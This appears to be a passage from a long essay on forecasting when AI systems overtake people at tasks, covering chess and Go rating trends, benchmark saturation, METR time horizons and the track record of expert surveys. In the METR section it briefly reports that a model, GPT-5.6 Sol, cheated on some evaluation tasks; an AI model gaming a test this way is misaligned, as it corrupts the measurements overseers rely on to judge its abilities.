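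More money and computing also speed progress. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that because a chess program's search tree branches at every move, exponential growth in computing produced only a linear increase in search depth. A laboratory that multiplies its computing by ten in one year gets an increase that would take more than six years if computing doubled every two. Concentrated effort can help too. Most of StarCraft's 20 years had passed before DeepMind took up the game, and AlphaStar's wins followed soon after. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress since 2024 on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both areas, and computers can check the answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

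General models can also be good at a task without being trained for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no training in controlling robots, yet it ranked sixth of the 44 systems that Yang and colleagues compared. GPT-5.5, released five months earlier and connected to the robot in the same way, ranked 39th. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, while the best specialised robot program scored 42%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found that the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks rose together from 2019 to 2025. Separate efforts on each benchmark could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence than the robot results, which are harder to explain that way.

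A benchmark may also cover only part of a skill, so a machine can overtake people on the test long before it overtakes them at the work itself. OpenVLA-OFT, a robot program in Yang and colleagues' study, succeeds in 97% of attempts on the LIBERO benchmark, but its level on RoboDojo is 657 Elo points lower. In another benchmark, randomising the scene would typically cut a success rate from 50% to 8%. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, outside simulation.

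In the two quick or near-expert cases from AI Impacts, programs that did well against people still had limits in practical use. Nine years after a program passed the trained annotator on ImageNet, people still recognised objects better than programs did in real use, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Thailand in which a system matched retina specialists but could not assess 8% to 39% of the photographs because their quality was too poor.

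Later starts and narrow tests probably explain much of the difference between 49 years for chess and one year for GPQA, but they cannot explain all of the recent speed-up. Yang and colleagues rated all their robot programs on the same scale, so neither a later start nor an easier test can explain why the best program gained about 70 Elo points per year before June 2026 and about 730 per year afterward.

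### The cases that have not finished

A list of tasks at which machines have overtaken people leaves out the tasks at which people still lead, so it makes crossings look faster and more certain than they are. AI Impacts discussed handling physical objects alongside chess, Go and draughts, and placed robots in the slow and fumbling part of the human range. It could not give a crossing time, so the task is missing from the table of durations. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) gives another example, reporting that AI still failed more than 95% of remote freelance projects as of April.

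The bias is strongest for recent tasks. If programs entered the human range at a task in 2023 and reached the top by December 2026, they took at most four years. Slower cases that began in 2023 have not finished, so a list of finished cases would show times getting shorter even if the pace of progress had never changed.

Such a list can miss many cases. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and counted one as solved once a model scored at least 80%. Models had solved 27 of them. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The median time for the solved benchmarks alone is the 14th fastest. If every unsolved benchmark turned out to take longer than every solved one, the median for all 52 would be halfway between the two slowest of the 27 solved times.

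That is an upper limit, because some of the newest benchmarks may fall quickly. A better method, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each unfinished case as "at least this long" and uses it only up to its present age. The robot benchmarks allow a test of the method. Suppose that a forecaster had known the following in December 2025:

| Robot tasks | Released | Known in December 2025 | Final time |
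|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot | May 2024 | saturated after 7 months | 7 months |
| LIBERO | June 2023 | saturated after at most 12 months | 12 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | unsaturated after 6 months | 16 months |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | May 2024 | unsaturated after 19 months | 21 months |

The two finished cases alone have a median of 9.5 months. To include the others, the forecaster works out what share of benchmarks remains unsaturated at each age:

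1. RoboTwin was only six months old, so it cannot show what happens at seven months. Three benchmarks had been out for that long, and one of them saturated, which leaves a share of 2/3.
2. Two benchmarks remained in the calculation at 12 months, and one saturated. The share falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The share first drops below one half at 12 months, so the new median estimate is 12 months. Both unfinished benchmarks have since saturated, and the median of the four final times is 14 months. Including the unfinished cases made the estimate more accurate, but it was still too low, which is not surprising with only four cases.

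The same calculation works for the AI Impacts durations, if the standard is to match the best people measured under comparable conditions. ImageNet took 3 years, Go at least 30, draughts up to 38 and chess 49. StarCraft is still unfinished after 28 years, and handling objects after 4, counting from RT-1, the best robot program of 2022. The share of tasks still unfinished falls to 5/6 at 3 years, to 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.56 at 30 years, and to 0.56 × 1/2 = 0.28 at 38 years. Including the unfinished tasks therefore raises the median from 34 years to 38.

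Three of the four finished cases are board games, and none of the six began after 2022, so 38 years is a poor guide to a task that a general model can already do fairly well. The one to two years that Margondai and colleagues report is a closer comparison for such a task, but that figure comes only from cases in which the model reached expert level. A forecaster who uses it should also count the tasks on which systems came close to the experts and then stalled, as happened for 20 years with diabetic retinopathy.

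## Projecting a date from a trend

Past durations give only a rough idea of when a machine will overtake people at a new task. If the task has its own record of rising scores, a forecaster can extend that record to the human level and read off a date. This takes five steps:

1. Choose a scale on which past progress follows a simple curve, ideally a straight line.
2. Collect the score of the best system at each date, letting each record stand until a better system breaks it.
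3. Fit the curve, using only figures that people had at the time of the forecast.
4. Find where the curve meets the score of the people named in the question.
5. Work out how far the date moves under other reasonable choices of data and curve, and give that range with the forecast.

Progress that looks steady on one scale can look explosive or sluggish on another. Grace (2013) gives chess as an example in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. If computers keep doubling in speed, the number of positions a program can examine grows exponentially, but its Elo rating rises in a straight line. The trend is therefore easier to extend when measured in Elo ratings.

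### Chess, forecast from 1983

The early ratings of chess programs come from scattered sources of uneven quality.

| Year | Program | Rating | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Probably Alex Bernstein's program | about 800 | Moravec's unsourced graph |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | about 1850 | Levy's estimate |
| 1980 | The best programs of the year | about 2000 | Grace's 2013 study |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | US rating, given by Levy |

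Suppose that a forecaster had these four figures at the end of 1983. The line that fits them best, in the sense of having the smallest total squared error, is

rating = 790 + 52.7 × (year − 1957)

The highest human rating by then was Fischer's 2785, from July 1972, according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*. The line reaches 2785 after (2785 − 790) / 52.7 = 37.9 years, around the start of 1995. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in a match in May 1997, so a forecast made 14 years ahead would have been about two years early.

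The human record also rose, but slowly. Kasparov raised it to 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen to 2882 in 2014, a gain of 97 points in 42 years. Using 2851 instead of 2785 as the target would have delayed the predicted date by little more than a year.

The forecast was partly lucky, because it depends heavily on the doubtful figure for 1957. AI Impacts notes that people commonly place the programs of the 1950s and 1960s anywhere from 800 to 1200. Refitting the line shows how much this matters:

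| Data used | Points gained per year | Line reaches 2785 |
|---|---|---|
| All four figures, with 800 for 1957 | 53 | 1995 |
| All four figures, with 1200 for 1957 | 36 | 2001 |
| Only 1978, 1980 and 1983 | 70 | 1991 |

A forecast made in 1983 should have been "about 1995, probably between 1991 and 2001". The four data points lie within 50 rating points of the first line, but a close fit to so few points is weak evidence that the line is right. The error could therefore be much larger than the year or so that the fit suggests.

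### Why another chess record gives 2006

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. According to Grace, the top rating on its list rose smoothly by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Subtracting 50 points a year from Rybka's 2902 in 2006 gives roughly 1850 for 1985, 2100 for 1990 and 2350 for 1995. Programs on this list passed Kasparov's record rating in 2006, nine years after his match against Deep Blue.

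The two dates differ mainly because the Swedish testers run every program on standard hardware, while Belle and Deep Blue were purpose-built machines. By the same backward calculation, the best program on the Swedish list in 1997 was rated about 2450, roughly 400 points below Kasparov's peak. When Deep Blue's makers planned their hardware, they expected 200 points from every tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, a machine a hundred times as fast as those used for the list would have closed the gap. A forecaster should therefore use the record of special machines to predict when any machine will beat the champion, and the Swedish list to predict when a program on an ordinary computer will.

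Rating lists also contain jumps that have little to do with progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one large jump on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. It came in 2008 and equaled four years of ordinary progress. That year the testers switched to faster computers, just as a much better version of Rybka appeared. The switch raised the average program's rating by 120 points. On another list, all the leading programs lost about 200 points at once in 2012, almost certainly because the people who run it changed their method.

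Copied data need checking too. Our World in Data (2026) had to copy its top chess ratings for 1985 to 2019 from a video by hand.

### Why deeper search paid so steadily

Levy and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn estimated that a chess program needs a computer about six times as fast to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, ran matches between versions of the program that differed only in speed. Grace reports that each extra level added around 200 rating points in the range from 1400 to 2000.

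Computers meanwhile became faster by a fairly constant percentage each year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power grew by 38% a year. At that rate, it increased sixfold about every five and a half years, enough for one more level of search. At 200 points per level, this exponential growth in computing power produced a linear rise in ratings of about 36 points a year.

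That figure is close to the programs' actual improvement of 37.6 points a year. Thompson and colleagues also find that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with 242 more rating points, and that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in ratings. Going by these numbers, nearly all of the improvement came from faster hardware rather than better programming.

That conclusion is probably wrong. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades in which computers became faster, so comparing ratings with computing alone attributes the effect of both to computing. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments, which show that more computing makes programs stronger but not how much of the historical gain came from it. The gains per level that Ken Thompson found also shrank above 2000 points, so hardware should have contributed less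 in later years.

Running old and new programs on the same hardware better separates the effects of hardware and software. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8, which had an Elo rating of about 3400 on modern hardware. Limited to the computing power of an ordinary 1997 PC, it still played at about 3000, and Hippke estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 PC. In principle, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program.

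*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. A good home processor became eight times as fast between those years. Giving the old version eight times the computing raised its rating by 189 points. The new version was 379 points stronger on a public rating list and 631 points stronger when the two played each other. Hardware therefore explains between 30% and 50% of the progress. Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of chess progress over four decades, although she calls the evidence very noisy.

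The split matters when one of the two sources of progress is likely to change. Suppose programs are 500 points behind the champion and gain 50 points a year, half of them from better hardware. They should catch up in 10 years, but they would need 20 if hardware stopped improving.

### Go before AlphaGo

Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Go players measure differences in strength by the *handicap*, the number of extra stones the weaker player gets on the board at the start. Until 2000, the winner of a computer tournament called the Ing Cup could play strong young trainees for prizes, which were larger for smaller handicaps. Progress was more uneven than in chess. The record improved from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not improve at all over another three-year stretch.

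In 2006 programmers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*. Earlier programs had to judge unfinished positions, which is very hard in Go. The new method instead plays many random games, called play-outs, from the current position to the end. It counts how often each move leads to a win and uses more of the later play-outs on the moves that are doing best. Thompson and colleagues report that this brought a program to advanced amateur level on a small 9×9 board.

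Play-outs also let Go programs benefit more from faster computers. Doubling the number of play-outs added around 100 rating points, so a program could beat a copy of itself that had half the computing power about 65% of the time, though the gains shrank with each doubling. On the full-size board, Zen19, one of the best programs, gained close to one rank a year on a public server between 2009 and 2013. A rank is worth about a stone, so the new method seems to have mostly continued the old trend on the full board rather than changed its slope.

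Someone extrapolating the trend in 2014 would also have needed to know the handicap at which the best programs could play evenly with a leading professional. At a stone a year, a four-stone handicap would disappear by 2018 and an eight-stone handicap by 2022. Before AlphaGo's matches, AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* described Go programs as "not yet superhuman, but getting close", based on Grace's data.

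AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. The four-stone forecast would have been too late by one or two years, depending on which win counts, and the eight-stone forecast by five or six. Either would have been useful, given that programs had needed at least 30 years to get from beginner level to that point.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

The trend did much worse at predicting how strong programs would become. Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs gained an average of 84 rating points a year from the 1970s onward. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo, won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo formula, that result amounts to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(89/11) = 363 points, or more than four years of average progress in five months. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3,800, a gap of 1,335 points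 that would have taken 16 years to gain at the average rate.

AlphaGo looks less exceptional when strength is plotted against computing power instead of time. The version that beat Lee used 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics chips and 48 of Google's own AI chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate this at no less than 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. Most earlier Go programs were written by one or two people or a university group. In Go as in chess, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with about 246 more points, so a laboratory that used a thousand times as much as its rivals could expect a lead of 738 points. At the average pace, programs would have needed almost nine years to gain that much.

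Computing probably accounts for only part of the jump. It explains 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs, compared with 88% in chess, and Go programs typically lie about 400 points above or below the fitted line. Better methods must explain some of the rest. A forecaster who plotted strength against computing in 2014 would also have had to predict that a wealthy company would take up the game.

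### Controlled experiments on Hex

Historical trends combine the effects of better methods, faster computers and larger budgets. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones avoided this by training many programs with the same method and varying only the resources and the size of the game. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained the programs by AlphaZero-style self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

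On each board, programs played almost at random until the computing used to train them passed a threshold. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing, until they reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. Because the pattern was regular, researchers could use results from small boards to predict how much computing a larger board would need.

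Jones also measured how far computing during training can replace computing during play. A program with ten times as much training could match the same opponents with about one-fifteenth of the search during play. This stops working once the program is hardly searching at all.

Part of AlphaGo's apparent leap may come from this trade-off between computing used in training and computing used in play. Thompson and colleagues measured the hardware on which Go programs played, so a program that had already used a great deal of computing in training would look surprisingly strong. Forecasters should count both kinds of computing where they can. They should also measure how much extra computing improves play in each game separately, because a tenfold increase added about twice as many points in Jones's experiments as in the records for chess and Go.

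### Tasks scored in percentages

A straight line cannot work forever on a benchmark, because no system can score more than 100%. Forecasters often use a *logistic curve* instead, which starts slowly, rises fastest at its midpoint and then flattens out below a ceiling:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when the score is half of L), and k sets how steep the curve is.

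Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint then affect the scores only through the product L × e^(−km). A high ceiling with a late midpoint produces almost the same early scores as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. The following two curves have ceilings of 100% and 50%:

| Year | Ceiling 100% (k = 1, m = 4) | Ceiling 50% (k = 1.063, m = 3.09) |
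|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 44.2% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 47.8% |

If people score 65%, a machine on the first curve overtakes them after about 4.6 years, and a machine on the second never does. Nobody could tell the curves apart at year 2, and even at year 3 they differ by only three percentage points, about the same as the random error on a 200-question test.

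Real fits have the same weakness. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits curves to the best scores of language models on five benchmarks, with only seven to ten points for each. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible. On two mathematics benchmarks, a straight line fit better than any S-shaped curve, although it too must eventually pass 100%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 92% fit far better than a straight line but barely better than another S-shaped curve. By then, models had already passed the curve's midpoint and the experts' score.

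It helps to set the ceiling from knowledge of the test instead of estimating it from early scores. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, has errors in 6.5% of its questions, according to a study that Margondai and colleagues cite. A forecaster could therefore have set its ceiling at about 94% in advance, and the curve fitted afterwards also gave 94%. This assumes that models will eventually get every sound question right. If progress might stall earlier, as on the second curve in the table, the forecaster needs to keep some probability on "never".

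### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that tracking a long trend requires a scale that can outlast any single test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

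Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times people on each task, then runs each model on it about eight times. For each model, it fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizons of the best models at successive dates form the trend.

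*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023.

Even a forecaster who knew the trend well has underestimated progress. In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. That was already more than the long-run trend implied. By early March, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.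 However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone could not show how much faster progress had become.

The intervals are so wide because too few of the tasks are long enough to measure recent models well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Smaller changes to the analysis also affect the estimates. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

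The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make the slope wrong.

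Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could rise quickly through the easy range with little gain in ability, and a line fitted to that period would be too steep to predict later progress.

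To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings still needed:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Suppose the target is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the starting point is Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 197 days | February 2028 |
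| 5.3 hours | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 66 hours | 131 days | July 2026 |

Uncertainty about the starting value alone moves the date by 16 months. The earliest date has already passed, and the June results for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart to show whether any model had reached the target by then. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter as long as the one for 50%. On that estimate, reaching the target at 80% would take two more doublings, or almost nine months at the faster rate.

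A machine with a 160-hour horizon would succeed at month-long tasks half the time. A skilled person might succeed more often or do better work, so reaching that horizon would not by itself mean that the machine had overtaken people. Margondai and colleagues report that on a set of AI research tasks, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems when both had 32 hours.

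In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on software tasks that a computer can check is therefore a poor guide to tasks where success is a matter of opinion.

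## Using expert forecasts and correcting for their record

A forecaster can extend a trend only if someone has recorded past scores. For many tasks nobody has, so forecasters usually rely on expert judgement instead. The weight they give it should depend on how accurate similar forecasts have been.

### Early predictions about chess and Go

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. John McCarthy, another founder, made his bet with David Levy in 1968 and lost it in 1978. Levy did not lose a match to a program until 1989, when Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0.

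The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), where he extended the trend in chess ratings and expected a program to beat the best players by 2000. In 2014, Wired interviewed Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and whose Go program, Crazy Stone, had just beaten a professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. Coulom guessed that a machine would win without a handicap in ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

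| Forecaster | Event | Years expected | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 10 | 39 |
| McCarthy, 1968 | A program beats Levy in a match | 10 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A program beats the best chess players | at most 10 | 7 |
| Coulom, 2014 | A program beats a top Go professional on even terms | about 10 | 2 |

All of them expected about ten years, but the actual waits ranged from two to 39 years. People may remember these predictions because they were so wrong or so right, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts err. They do show that a forecast of "ten years" can be much too long or much too short. Coulom knew as much about Go programs as anyone, and his forecast was off by a factor of five. Kurzweil, who worked from a measured trend, came closest.

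### The 2016 survey

Asking many experts the same questions avoids selecting predictions because they are famous. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. They estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and between 24 and 52 people judged each one. The combined answers put 20 of the 32 within ten years.

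Respondents were similar to non-respondents in seniority and country, but their work had fewer citations, 2,741 on average against 4,528. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 rerun of the survey with 2,778 researchers, in which people working in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average. A panel with too few people from the big laboratories could err in the opposite direction, because its members may not know what those laboratories are about to release.

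The wording of the questions had a large effect. In 2016 some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, which the researchers call the *fixed-probabilities* framing. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, the *fixed-years* framing. Consistent forecasters would give matching answers either way. For composing a Top 40 song, however, the median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, while the median chance within ten years was 27.5%. If the chance is the same every year, 27.5% in ten years implies a 50% chance after

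10 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.725) ≈ 22 years

so the framing roughly doubled the wait. The 2023 survey had the same gap on a much broader question, when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years.

The effect is less regular for single milestones. Rethink Priorities researcher Levermore (2023) checked ten of them and found that asking about fixed years gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and her co-authors average the two.

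The result also depends on how analysts combine hundreds of answers into a single date. The published median for the broad question in 2023 was 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers differently and got 2073. Anyone who quotes a panel's date should therefore check how the question was asked and how the answers were combined.

### Scoring the forecasts

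Levermore judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. Because a feasible milestone could still be a year from completion, he compared these results with what the experts had expected after five and a half years rather than six and a half.

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
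| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Each group came out about as often as the experts' probabilities implied. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones in all.

He then calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore had only the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, so he rounded each forecast down to the nearest of those, or up to 10% if it was lower. The arithmetic is short:

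- Six milestones happened although the rounded forecast was 10%. Each adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.
- Seven had a forecast of 50%. Each adds 0.25, whether it happened or not.
- For the other 19, the forecast was 10% and nothing happened, or 90% and the milestone was met. Each adds 0.01.

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21.

That number means little alone, so Levermore changed the forecasts in three ways and scored them again.

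| Forecasts | Brier score | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' own dates | 0.21 | |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 | Did the experts expect progress too soon overall? |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | Did they expect it too late overall? |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 | Did they know which milestones would come first? |

Every change made the score worse. Levermore concluded that the experts had the general pace about right and some idea of the order, and that forecasters should trust the panel's remaining dates slightly more.

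The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. For longer waits, Levermore seems to have counted chances below 10% as zero to get his figure (0.27 in the detailed results). Rounding them up to 10%, as he did elsewhere, gives 0.24. The same calculation from the medians he published gives 0.25 for shorter waits. The experts' own dates still do best, but by a smaller margin.

The evidence that the experts knew the order is weaker still. Levermore shuffled the dates only once. The average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine would match or beat the real forecasts by chance. Someone who knew only that ten milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the total in 2016 and rounding removed some of the detail in their forecasts.

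A few verdicts are also debatable. For example, Levermore judged that no AI had yet earned high marks for a high-school history essay. Reversing that judgement raises the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Sooner in text, later in games

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The largest errors fit this well. The six milestones that happened against a forecast of 10% were:

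- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python programs
- answering open-ended questions
- answering questions that have no agreed answer
- explaining a game program's moves
- building a 3D scene from a video

Four milestones had not happened by the date when experts had forecast a 50% chance that they would. Three were games: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. The fourth was folding laundry.

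Part of this pattern comes from how much effort laboratories put into each task, rather than how hard the task was. The experts were judging what a well-funded laboratory could do, while Levermore could count only what laboratories had done and disclosed. Companies had strong commercial reasons to work on text and code, but few to work on beating people at Angry Birds. The disputes over wording described earlier, about StarCraft and Atari, also affect the results for games. A forecaster can still use the pattern when the question is whether a machine will win in public, because a panel's date for a neglected game is then likely to be too early.

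### The objection from the 2022 survey

Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and was at first even more impressed. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, which is what unbiased medians should produce. The only outcome outside their 90% range was that no program had beaten the best players at Angry Birds. The experts had predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did reach that milestone that year.

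Alexander changed his mind after the next survey, from summer 2022. Grace's team kept the questions identical, including those about milestones that AI had already met. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus had beaten professionals, among them a World Series of Poker champion, and all three people who judged the milestones for Alexander's article agreed that this met the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents didn't expect a program good enough to win the World Series until 2027. They also predicted 2025 for two milestones that AI had met in 2021: grouping unfamiliar images and writing a sorting program in Python.

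Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. It could not apply to these milestones, which had not been met when respondents answered, yet the median forecasts were still five, four, five, ten and nine years away. The order in which respondents in 2022 expected milestones to be met also had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

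His explanation is that people without a worked-out view pick a wait that sounds reasonable. An expert who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless says "six years" in 2016 and "six years" again in 2022. If a machine succeeds in 2023, the first answer looks much more accurate than the second, even though the expert knew just as much both times. The predictions about chess and Go, which were all for about ten years, seem to follow the same pattern.

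Alexander could test this idea by comparing forecasts from 2016 and 2022. Experts with real knowledge should keep the same dates unless they learn something new, while experts who habitually predict the same number of years ahead should give dates six years later. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, so the answers reflect some knowledge and a good deal of habit.

The design of the surveys may explain some of the respondents' ignorance. In 2023 each respondent dated only four randomly chosen milestones, so a specialist in computer vision might have had to judge progress in poker. A panel of people who follow the particular task should do better. Even the large panel learned something from the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the dates for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average moved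 one year earlier.

### The milestones in December 2026

More of the milestones have since come due or been overtaken. The expected dates below come from Alexander's tables.

| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
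| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best human score was 90. The 2016 panel's forecast was 26 years too late and the 2022 panel's was only two years too late, so six more years of knowledge helped a great deal on this question.

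Experts made their largest known error on another mathematical milestone, which the researchers added to their survey in 2023. It requires an AI to take a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human help. The 2023 respondents expected this in 27 years, or 2050. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers was about 2054.

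In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem*, reported that mathematicians had not yet verified the solution. The case is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, because AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so a strict judge might ask how much help the systems had. Whatever the answer, the experts' forecast was far off, since they expected to wait 27 years and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three.

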